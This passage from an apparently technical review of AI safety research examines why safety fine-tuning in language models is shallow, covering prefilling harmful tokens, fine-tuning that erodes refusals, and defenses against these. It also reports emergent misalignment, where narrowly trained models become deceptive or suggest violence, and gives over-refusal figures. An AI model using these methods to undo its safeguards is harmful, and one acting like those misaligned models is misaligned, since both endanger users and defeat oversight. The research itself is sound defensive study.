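| 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

At position 1 the divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.90), or 2.16. The safety-trained model gets past the third token of the harmful answer with probability 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.6%, compared with 83% for the base model. The safety training works very well in ordinary use, but if a reply does get past the third token, the two models behave nearly alike from then on.

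The real models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. The chat versions began about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with one of a few stock refusals. The base models could also reply safely if given an opening. Without one, base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma to 85.4%. When they were given the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", these figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

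Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety fine-tuning to how developers train models to refuse. The example replies people write for supervised fine-tuning don't start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model never sees how to recover. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a low score for continuing one.

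### Two remedies

Their first remedy was to add the missing examples to the training data. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, the refusal came right after the request half the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with the chat model's original replies, to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content when its reply had already started badly.

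| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training did become deeper. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove them. Greater depth came with greater durability here, but the main comparison is with a model that had no extra safety training, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than its depth.

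The second remedy protects the opening tokens while someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. At each position *t*, it multiplies the usual training signal by

*w* = 2σ(β × [log *p*(old) − log *p*(new)]),

where *p*(old) and *p*(new) are the probabilities of the training token before and after the change so far, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal and *w* is 1. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for tokens two to five and to 0.1 after that, with an intermediate value for the first token. Once fine-tuning has made a token about 2.7 times as probable, *w* has dropped to 0.24 at positions two to five but only to 0.95 later in the reply. The new task can reshape the body of a reply and leave its opening largely as it was.

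| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2 before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protected | Gemma before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

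The figures are the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. Protecting the opening barely reduced performance on the new tasks, except that Llama-2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% in mathematics.

Gemma's results in this table weaken the link between depth and durability. The effects of its safety training were concentrated in the first few tokens, as Llama-2's were, yet harmless fine-tuning barely changed them. A shallow change can evidently survive at least some kinds of later training.

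Other training methods also change the depth. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, explain why direct preference optimisation teaches refusal weakly. Let *s* be how many times more probable the safe reply has become since the start of this training, and *h* the same ratio for the harmful reply. DPO's push on both replies is proportional to

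*h*^β / (*s*^β + *h*^β),

where β is again a constant, separate from the one above. The fraction starts at one half. By the time *s*^β is nine times *h*^β it has fallen to a tenth, even if the refusal is still not very likely in absolute terms. Zhao and colleagues kept the push towards refusal constant, included harmful openings in the training data and added a separate penalty for harmful replies. Fewer attacks then succeeded.

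*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, over the first 128 positions, a staged training schedule suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Pretraining stayed the same in all these experiments, so if a chat model's safety fine-tuning is shallow, its pretraining need not be the cause.

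### Inside the network

A change that looks small in the output could still be large inside the model. Early studies suggested that it was small there too.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used toy models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model had learned in pretraining to count the letter *a* in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that usually had one more *b* than *a*. If *b* had been very rare in pretraining, the model kept counting *a* and added one instead of learning to count *b*. They call this kind of thin addition to an existing ability a wrapper. When the learning rate in fine-tuning was low, as few as 5 to 15 of the network's units accounted for the wrapper.

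Similarly, small models that wrote children's stories kept the ability to write plot twists after fine-tuning meant to remove it. A further 30 steps of training on stories with twists brought twists back to between 44% and 88% of their stories. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% after the same training.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate changed the underlying ability more, so developers who use a low rate to protect general abilities may get shallower safety training.

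Research on chat models suggested the same. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues report that a single direction in a model's internal activity (a particular combination of its units) largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Increasing activity along this direction made models refuse harmless requests too. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), by Wei and colleagues, traces safety behaviour to a small share of the weights.

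*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examines 11 sets of refusals, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each set had its own direction in the model's activations. Steering the model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, which suggests that the refusals share a core mechanism but differ in style. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

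That signal may even get stronger as a harmful reply continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity the longer they went on. The difference was clear only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's reply, and was much weaker in the ordinary words of the text. The model's internal activity seems to contain the information needed for a late refusal, but standard safety training doesn't connect it to the output beyond the opening.

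### Is there a separate safety part?

If safety training occupied its own small part of the network, a developer could freeze that part and fine-tune the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights and found the *k* directions that accounted for most of the difference. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful examples, and calculated how much of each new change Δ lay along those directions:

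share = ‖*P*Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where *P* keeps only the part of Δ along the *k* directions and ‖ ‖ measures size. If the directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have had a larger share there than mathematics did. The shares were about the same, and no larger than for directions chosen at random.

The directions did matter, but for useful learning as well as harmful learning. Changes confined to them improved mathematical ability more than equally large changes along random directions, and they also increased the harm done by harmful training. When Ponkshe and colleagues filtered these directions out of an update that mixed mathematics with harmful examples, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning.

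This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a small part of the network can control refusals and also serve other functions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for separate groups of directions, mainly in the weights, while Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction in the network's activity that had a strong effect. But the newer result makes "thin layer" a misleading picture. If safety training shares its most influential directions with ordinary skills, later training for those skills could unintentionally disturb it.

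### Training on reasons for refusing

Developers can also train a model to work through why a request is harmful before it replies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this on three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters by adding written reasoning before each safety decision in the fine-tuning data. It compared this method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, much as DPO does. Fine-tuning with and without the reasoning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO requires pairs, so it used a different set of 11,179.

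The first two result columns show attack success rates on two test sets that include disguised requests. The last shows over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| with reasons | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
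| ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| with reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| with reasons | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

On StrongREJECT, training on reasons clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma. It also cut over-refusal in all three models. On WildJailbreak, it helped little or not at all, while ORPO helped a lot. The over-refusal figures may be too low for the models trained on reasons, because Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

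The methods also produced different internal mechanisms for refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training on reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after the first two methods, but built up gradually through the network after training on reasons. By this measure, training on reasons goes deeper. Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again afterwards, so we don't know whether these refusals would also last longer.

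### Shallowness and the length of pretraining

Safety training may need to make only a small change if pretraining has already supplied the rest. The base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma mostly wrote safe replies when the reply was started for them with a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found that even the first layer usually contributed to refusal, and suggest that models acquire their concepts of harm in pretraining. On this view, shallow safety training is a sign of a capable base model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise the opposing worry in *Beyond Safe Data* that training may be fragile if it changes behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities intact. Both views can be true, because connecting a refusal to an existing concept of harm does not remove the harmful knowledge.

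None of these results links shallowness to the length of pretraining. Zhou et al. used one main base model, and Lin et al. compared three pairs of finished models. Qi et al., Ponkshe et al. and Nguyen et al. used finished public models, which differ in their data and design as well as their token counts. The program-length study compared random, pretrained and post-trained weights but did not vary the pretraining budget.

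Jain and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of pretraining length. They pretrained toy models of about 3 million parameters for between 10,000 and 200,000 steps, but their main results compare how common a skill was in pretraining, not how long pretraining lasted. On their counting task, when the skill was common, fine-tuned models tended to use it properly instead of relying on the add-one shortcut. Extending this result to safety training is a guess, but if a longer run gives a model more practice at recognising rare kinds of harm, safety training might become less superficial, with the model responding to the harm itself rather than to a cue that happens to accompany it.

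A researcher could test this directly by giving the same safety training to several checkpoints from one pretraining run, then measuring the divergence at each position or the length of the shortest program that makes each checkpoint refuse reliably. The divergence would need careful interpretation because it depends on how often the checkpoint began a refusal before safety training. In the invented example, safety training raised that rate from 10% to 98%, and the divergence at the first token was 2.16. If a later checkpoint started at 50%, raising it to the same 98% would give a divergence of only 0.60. Safety training would have changed the later checkpoint far less, but both finished models would be equally likely to open with a refusal.

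## Why does later fine-tuning weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for another purpose often lowers its refusal rate, even when the new data is harmless. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. First, the new training may overwrite the weights that produce refusals. Second, the curvature of the new task's loss may steer updates towards those weights. Third, the model may still detect that a request is harmful but no longer turn that signal into a refusal. There is some evidence for the first and third mechanisms, but nobody has measured the second directly. The experiments used finished models, so they don't show whether longer pretraining makes any of this worse.

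### From 2023 to 2026

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reported that later fine-tuning weakened safety training in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets made the models less safe, though harmful data did more damage.

Newer models show the same pattern, with exceptions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. (Max Springer's group is separate from the Springer group that studied overtraining.) Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all its weights on dialogue summaries, general instructions or school mathematics raised the score to between 1.38 and 1.77. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised it to 3.65, and on openly harmful examples to 4.51. Qwen3-1.7B was less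 robust. Fine-tuning it on 100 mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 it reached after harmful examples.

The fine-tuning method also affects how much safety training weakens. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

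| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

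The most extreme figures come from models that no developer would release. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama did little better than guessing on MMLU. The version of Llama fine-tuned with LoRA is more worrying in practice, because it kept most of its knowledge and still gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the requests.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses of safety in the same two models. Training on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, raised attack success from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues used only 100 Dolly examples and measured attack success of 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. The two groups tested the models on different harmful requests, and Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times as high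 and made five passes through the data instead of three.

### Comparing safety at the same level of skill

With such large differences between set-ups, a loss of refusals means little unless we also know what the model gained. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should set a capability goal, choose the fine-tuning settings that meet it, and only then compare safety. They illustrate this with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts LoRA's weight changes to keep them close to the direction in which safety training had moved the model. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics:

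| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest settings | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate settings | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version had learned very little mathematics, so its 2.5% is a poor guide to what the method can do. The most accurate version learned nearly as much as LoRA and gave less than half as many harmful replies. But on science questions, Qwen3-8B was slightly less accurate with SafeLoRA's most accurate settings than with LoRA, and it gave harmful replies to 9.7% of requests, compared with 5.7% for LoRA.

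Watts and colleagues applied the same reasoning to pretraining length by comparing forgetting in models that had learned a new task equally well. A similar test of refusals would have to account for the fact that the late checkpoint usually starts with a higher score, so it needs a smaller gain to reach the same final score. Matching models by final score and matching them by gain could lead to different conclusions, so it would be worth reporting both.

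### Overwriting the weights that carry refusal

The simplest explanation is that refusals and the new task depend on some of the same weights. Each training example changes the weights to make its own reply more likely, and that change can also make refusals less likely, even if the example's content is harmless. If so, choosing examples that don't make refusals less likely should protect the model.

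Guo and colleagues tested this prediction. They ranked harmless examples by how much their effect on the weights conflicted with safety, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the least conflict. Attacks still succeeded 52.7% to 54.6% of the time, depending on how much extra safety training the model had received beforehand. With 100 random examples, they succeeded 63.4% to 83.0% of the time. A second way of ranking the examples protected the model less, and in one of three cases did worse than random choice. Conflict therefore affects how much safety the model loses, but training on low-conflict examples doesn't prevent the loss.

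Bach and colleagues measured how strongly each example pushed the model's weights, instead of in which direction. The examples with the strongest push raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with a middling push. Many of the damaging examples called for a one-word or very short answer where the model would normally write at length. Capping the size of each training step did not fix the problem, so the kind of example seems to matter as well. In the last layer, the damaging examples also pushed the weights more towards their values before safety training, but only slightly.

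Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety shares its most influential directions with ordinary learning, which also fits the overwriting account. This overlap would explain why nobody has found a set of harmless examples that leaves refusals unchanged. But Guo and colleagues ranked their examples at the start of training, and the update an example produces changes as the weights change, so training that doesn't conflict with safety at first may do so later.

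### Curvature that bends training towards refusal

Max Springer and colleagues built a theory on that possibility. It has three conditions: refusals depend strongly on a few directions in the weights, updates from the new task are at first almost at right angles to those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss turns the updates towards them as training continues.

Two weights are enough to show how this works. Let the new task need *x* and let refusal need *s* to stay at zero. Both start at zero, and the loss on the new task is

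L = −*x* − *cxs*,

where *c* measures how strongly the two weights are coupled. The slope in the direction of *s* is −*cx*, which is zero at the start, so the first step leaves refusals alone. After a training time *t* (the learning rate times the number of steps), *x* has grown to about *t*. The growing *x* pushes on *s*, which reaches about ½*ct*². If the damage to refusals is ½λ*s*², where λ is the curvature of refusal, it comes to

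λ*c*²*t*⁴ / 8.

With λ = 100 and *c* = 0.1, the damage is 0.125 at *t* = 1, 2 at *t* = 2 and about 10 at *t* = 3. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the new task had pushed on *s* directly from the start, *s* would have grown in proportion to *t*, and doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only 4. The theory could therefore explain why refusals sometimes hold for a few steps and then collapse.

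Max Springer and colleagues proved that the fourth-power growth holds for real networks early in training if the three conditions are met. They found that the curvature of safe replies was concentrated in a few directions, which supports the first condition. The third takes too much computation to measure in a large model, so they instead calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more harm, but after LoRA there was no clear relationship. The score depends only on where the weights end up, so it would be just as high if training had overwritten safety by going straight towards the sensitive directions rather than bending towards them.

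They also describe the loss of safety as inevitable, which goes beyond the evidence. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on dialogue summaries or mathematics, its harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10. The theory covers only the start of training, so it can't explain why some models become safer again on later passes, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed.

### A broken connection between harm and refusal

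Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harm but no longer connects that detection to a refusal. They call this connection routing, and place the fault in the last layers. They measured how strongly each layer of an aligned Llama model favoured refusing over complying. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and grew stronger.

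They then copied the original model's internal activity into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but that layer's activity almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore nearly everything wherever the fault lies. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative.

The other main evidence is curvature. Safety training made the loss on refusals about a hundred times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the curvature in one part of the last layer 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science questions. But this measure of curvature depends on how likely the model already is to refuse. In the simplest case, a single yes-or-no choice, it is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of refusing. Raising *p* from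 0.5 to 0.95 makes the curvature a hundred times smaller, and lowering *p* again to 0.83 makes it nearly twelve times larger. The rise in curvature may therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them, although this wouldn't explain why it appeared only in the last layers.

Refusals also come back easily. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of harm survived fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the apology result is weak evidence, because base models with no safety training also write mostly safe replies after such an opening. A better test would be to give the same ten safety examples to a model that had never had safety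 training and measure how much it improved. It should also check whether the model refuses harmless requests.

The three explanations can all be true at once. The connection to refusal has to be stored in some weights, fine-tuning could break it by overwriting those weights, and curvature could steer training toward them.

### What to expect from a sharper model

None of these studies compared checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, so the predictions here are inferences. They start from the finding in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that models become sharper when the learning rate falls late in pretraining.

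If overwriting is the main cause, a sharper model should lose refusals faster at the same fine-tuning learning rate, because each step changes its internal features more. A smaller learning rate should partly offset this.

The curvature theory implies a larger penalty. If the curvature of refusal λ and the coupling *c* both doubled, the same training time would cause eight times as much damage. Because damage grows with the fourth power of time, cutting the learning rate by about 40% would cancel the increase, but the model would learn less of the new task in the same number of steps. However, the curvature of refusal may not have risen with the sharpness that researchers measured on ordinary text.

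The routing account gives no clear prediction. Safety training may flatten the loss on refusals so much that the base model's sharpness hardly matters. Longer pretraining might give the model a clearer internal signal of harm, which wouldn't stop refusals from disappearing but could make them easier to restore. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, attack success after 100 examples was 32.7% instead of 63.6% for Qwen, and 63.3% instead of 75.4% for Llama, which suggests that sharpness does matter. But both models also kept more general knowledge, so the method may just have changed them less.

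### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning does more than reduce refusals. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

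This is a different failure from refusal erosion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared the result with a copy trained on secure code. Counting only refusals would have missed almost all of the difference between the two models. The insecure-code model refused 98.1% of harmful requests and the secure-code model refused 99.0%, but on a test of deception the insecure-code model's accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure-code model.

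How far bad behaviour spreads after narrow fine-tuning depends partly on the model before that training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that models behaved worse on prompts whose internal representations in the base model were closer to those of the training data. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training, including that of its pretrained version, to predict how badly it would answer each prompt afterwards. Superficial features of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that the rapid recovery others had reported after a little good training largely disappeared when it controlled for reply length.

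### Too much fine-tuning

The word "overtrained" in Schreiber and Goldstein's title refers to fine-tuning that continues after the model has nearly mastered the new task. Springer and colleagues use "overtraining" differently, to refer to the number of pretraining tokens.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They then had each model complete 240 sentences and scored how well-behaved the completions were. Most models had two training runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B scored significantly worse after insecure code in both runs, while three others scored worse in one.

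Larger models tended to be affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o. The correlation may depend on the few largest models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models trained on 13 datasets, and the model that changed the most had 14 billion parameters. Their largest model had 70 billion, so they could not have detected an effect that becomes consistent only above 200 billion.

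The two newest models in that study changed the least. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but otherwise changed little, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. Qwen may have changed so little because LoRA left part of its unusual architecture untouched. The study also trained each model only once on each dataset.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code one. By then the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and between 75% and 100% in individual runs. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that these checkpoints were unharmed. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This kept 97.7% of the task performance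 and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Early stopping may also be a mistake with harmless data, because it could have ended the training of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models before they recovered.

The Qwen3 models offer a rough check on whether long pretraining contributes to emergent misalignment. Each was pretrained on more than 30 trillion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters ranges from over 7,500 for the 4-billion-parameter model to about 130 for Qwen3-235B. Emergent misalignment appeared in both runs of the 235B model and in neither run of the 4B model. If a high ratio were the main cause, the 4B model should have been more affected than the 235B model. However, the models differ so much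 in size that the comparison can't rule out a weaker effect.

Changing the content of pretraining has had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in all four of its models, regardless of their pretraining data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable answers, one of them arbitrarily labelled misaligned. Raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the later spread of misalignment from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but made little difference on the easiest.

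In a related experiment, misalignment spread further across topics on tasks the model had learned well. If longer pretraining helps a model master more tasks, it might also let misalignment from narrow bad training spread further. But the experiment covered only six tasks, and Askin and colleagues varied the mix of pretraining data, not its length.

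## Does more pretraining data pull a model back to its earlier behaviour?

Safety training may be easy to undo because pretraining uses so much more data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, and that this tendency, which they call elasticity, grows with the amount of pretraining data. If they are right, more pretraining makes safety training less durable, even if the model initially refuses harmful requests just as well.

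Ji and colleagues support the idea that more pretraining data pulls a model back to its earlier behaviour with a theorem and experiments. The experiments show that a little training in the opposite direction quickly reverses fine-tuning, and a second group has confirmed this. The evidence linking this reversal to the amount of pretraining data is much weaker. It comes from one small model whose learning rate was falling as the data increased, and the theorem has serious gaps.

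### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a text compressor. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, arithmetic coding can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average number of bits per token is the training loss measured in bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length.

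The analysis of how datasets compete inside one model assumes that every token is a 0 or a 1, and that a dataset is a branching tree in which each path is a possible reply. It also assumes that the model learns the tree perfectly down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's number of parameters, and that a model trained on several datasets learns the average of their trees, weighted by dataset size.

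Some datasets are harder to compress than others. To compare them, Ji and colleagues define

normalised compression rate = log *M* − compression rate,

where *M* is the number of paths in the tree. With 1,024 paths, a code that treats them all as equally likely needs 10 bits per path. If the model needs only 6, the normalised rate is 4, leaving aside a scaling factor.

### The theorem and the springs

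Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ the data that someone later uses for fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and *l* the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. The theorem states that

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* × dγ₁/d*l*),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised rates on D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". It applies when *k* is very large and *l* very small.

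With 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 100 million safety tokens, *k* is 150,000. Later fine-tuning would change the model's compression of the safety data roughly 150,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining text. If compression of the pretraining text changed by a millionth of a bit, compression of the safety data would change by about 0.15 bits. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens would double *k*, and the developer would need 200 million safety tokens to bring it back to 150,000.

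Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one is 150,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the soft one by 15 centimetres stretches the stiff one by a thousandth of a millimetre. Similarly, fine-tuning should distort what the model learned from a small safety dataset far more than what it learned in pretraining.

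### Gaps in the theorem

The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. When a customer fine-tunes a chat model, the pretraining text is usually absent, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for predicting it. Any pull towards pretrained behaviour has to come from the weights, which the theorem does not describe. If the model did learn all three together, the safety examples would make up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the mixture, so it would probably refuse much less than a model that saw the same examples at the end of training.

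The proof also assumes that reply frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few replies are very common and most are rare, and that this distribution has the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. A safety dataset full of near-identical refusals could have a very different distribution from web text.

Even the direction of the effect is in doubt. A higher normalised rate means better compression according to the paper's formula, but the text says a lower rate does. Both rates rise as D₃ grows in the theorem, so it describes damage only if the text is right and the formula is wrong.

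The proof also contains a slip: when it calculates the change for D₁, it drops a term as large as the result. Let X be the frequency of a reply relative to the average, so that X averages 1, and let *m* be the average of 1/X. Unless all replies are equally common, *m* is greater than 1. With the missing term restored, the rates change by approximately

−(*m* − 1)/*k*² for D₁ and +(*m* − 1)/*k* for D₂.

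The rate for the safety data still changes *k* times as fast, but in the opposite direction. By the formula, new data would then make the model slightly worse at predicting pretraining text and slightly better at predicting safety data, which is the reverse of elasticity. The reason is that the three datasets have nothing in common, so anything that dilutes the pretraining text slightly improves the model's predictions of the safety data.

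The paper's project page at Peking University restates the theorem with the pretraining data in three parts, one resembling the safety data and another resembling the new data. This version is more realistic, since web text contains refusals, and the correction above does not apply to it. But it still assumes joint training, so the case for elasticity depends mainly on the experiments.

### Training forwards and backwards

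The first experiment tests what Ji and colleagues call resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. They split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a base model on each part in turn, and saved a version after each. Each version then wrote replies to new prompts. The researchers trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones (forwards) and later versions on the replies of earlier ones (backwards), and compared the training losses. If models resist fine-tuning, training backwards should be easier and give a lower loss.

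The table compares the first and third versions. The safety data comes from BeaverTails.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Loss going backwards | Loss going forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 0.184 | 0.235 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| Llama-2-7B | safety | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| Llama-2-13B | safety | 0.246 | 0.261 |
| Llama-3-8B | safety | 0.228 | 0.271 |

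Going backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which also covered a third dataset and neighbouring versions. But on the safety data, the two losses differed by less than 3% in six of the nine comparisons, and the closest pair was 0.2320 and 0.2327. Ji and colleagues give no error bars for these losses, so each small gap on the safety data is weak evidence on its own.

The lower loss may also reflect simpler text rather than resistance. A model early in fine-tuning may write shorter or more repetitive replies than it does later, and any model would learn such replies more easily. Training an unrelated model on both sets of replies would have tested this. The experiment also never returns a model to its pretrained state, because even the first version had been through a third of the fine-tuning.

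### Rebound after opposite training

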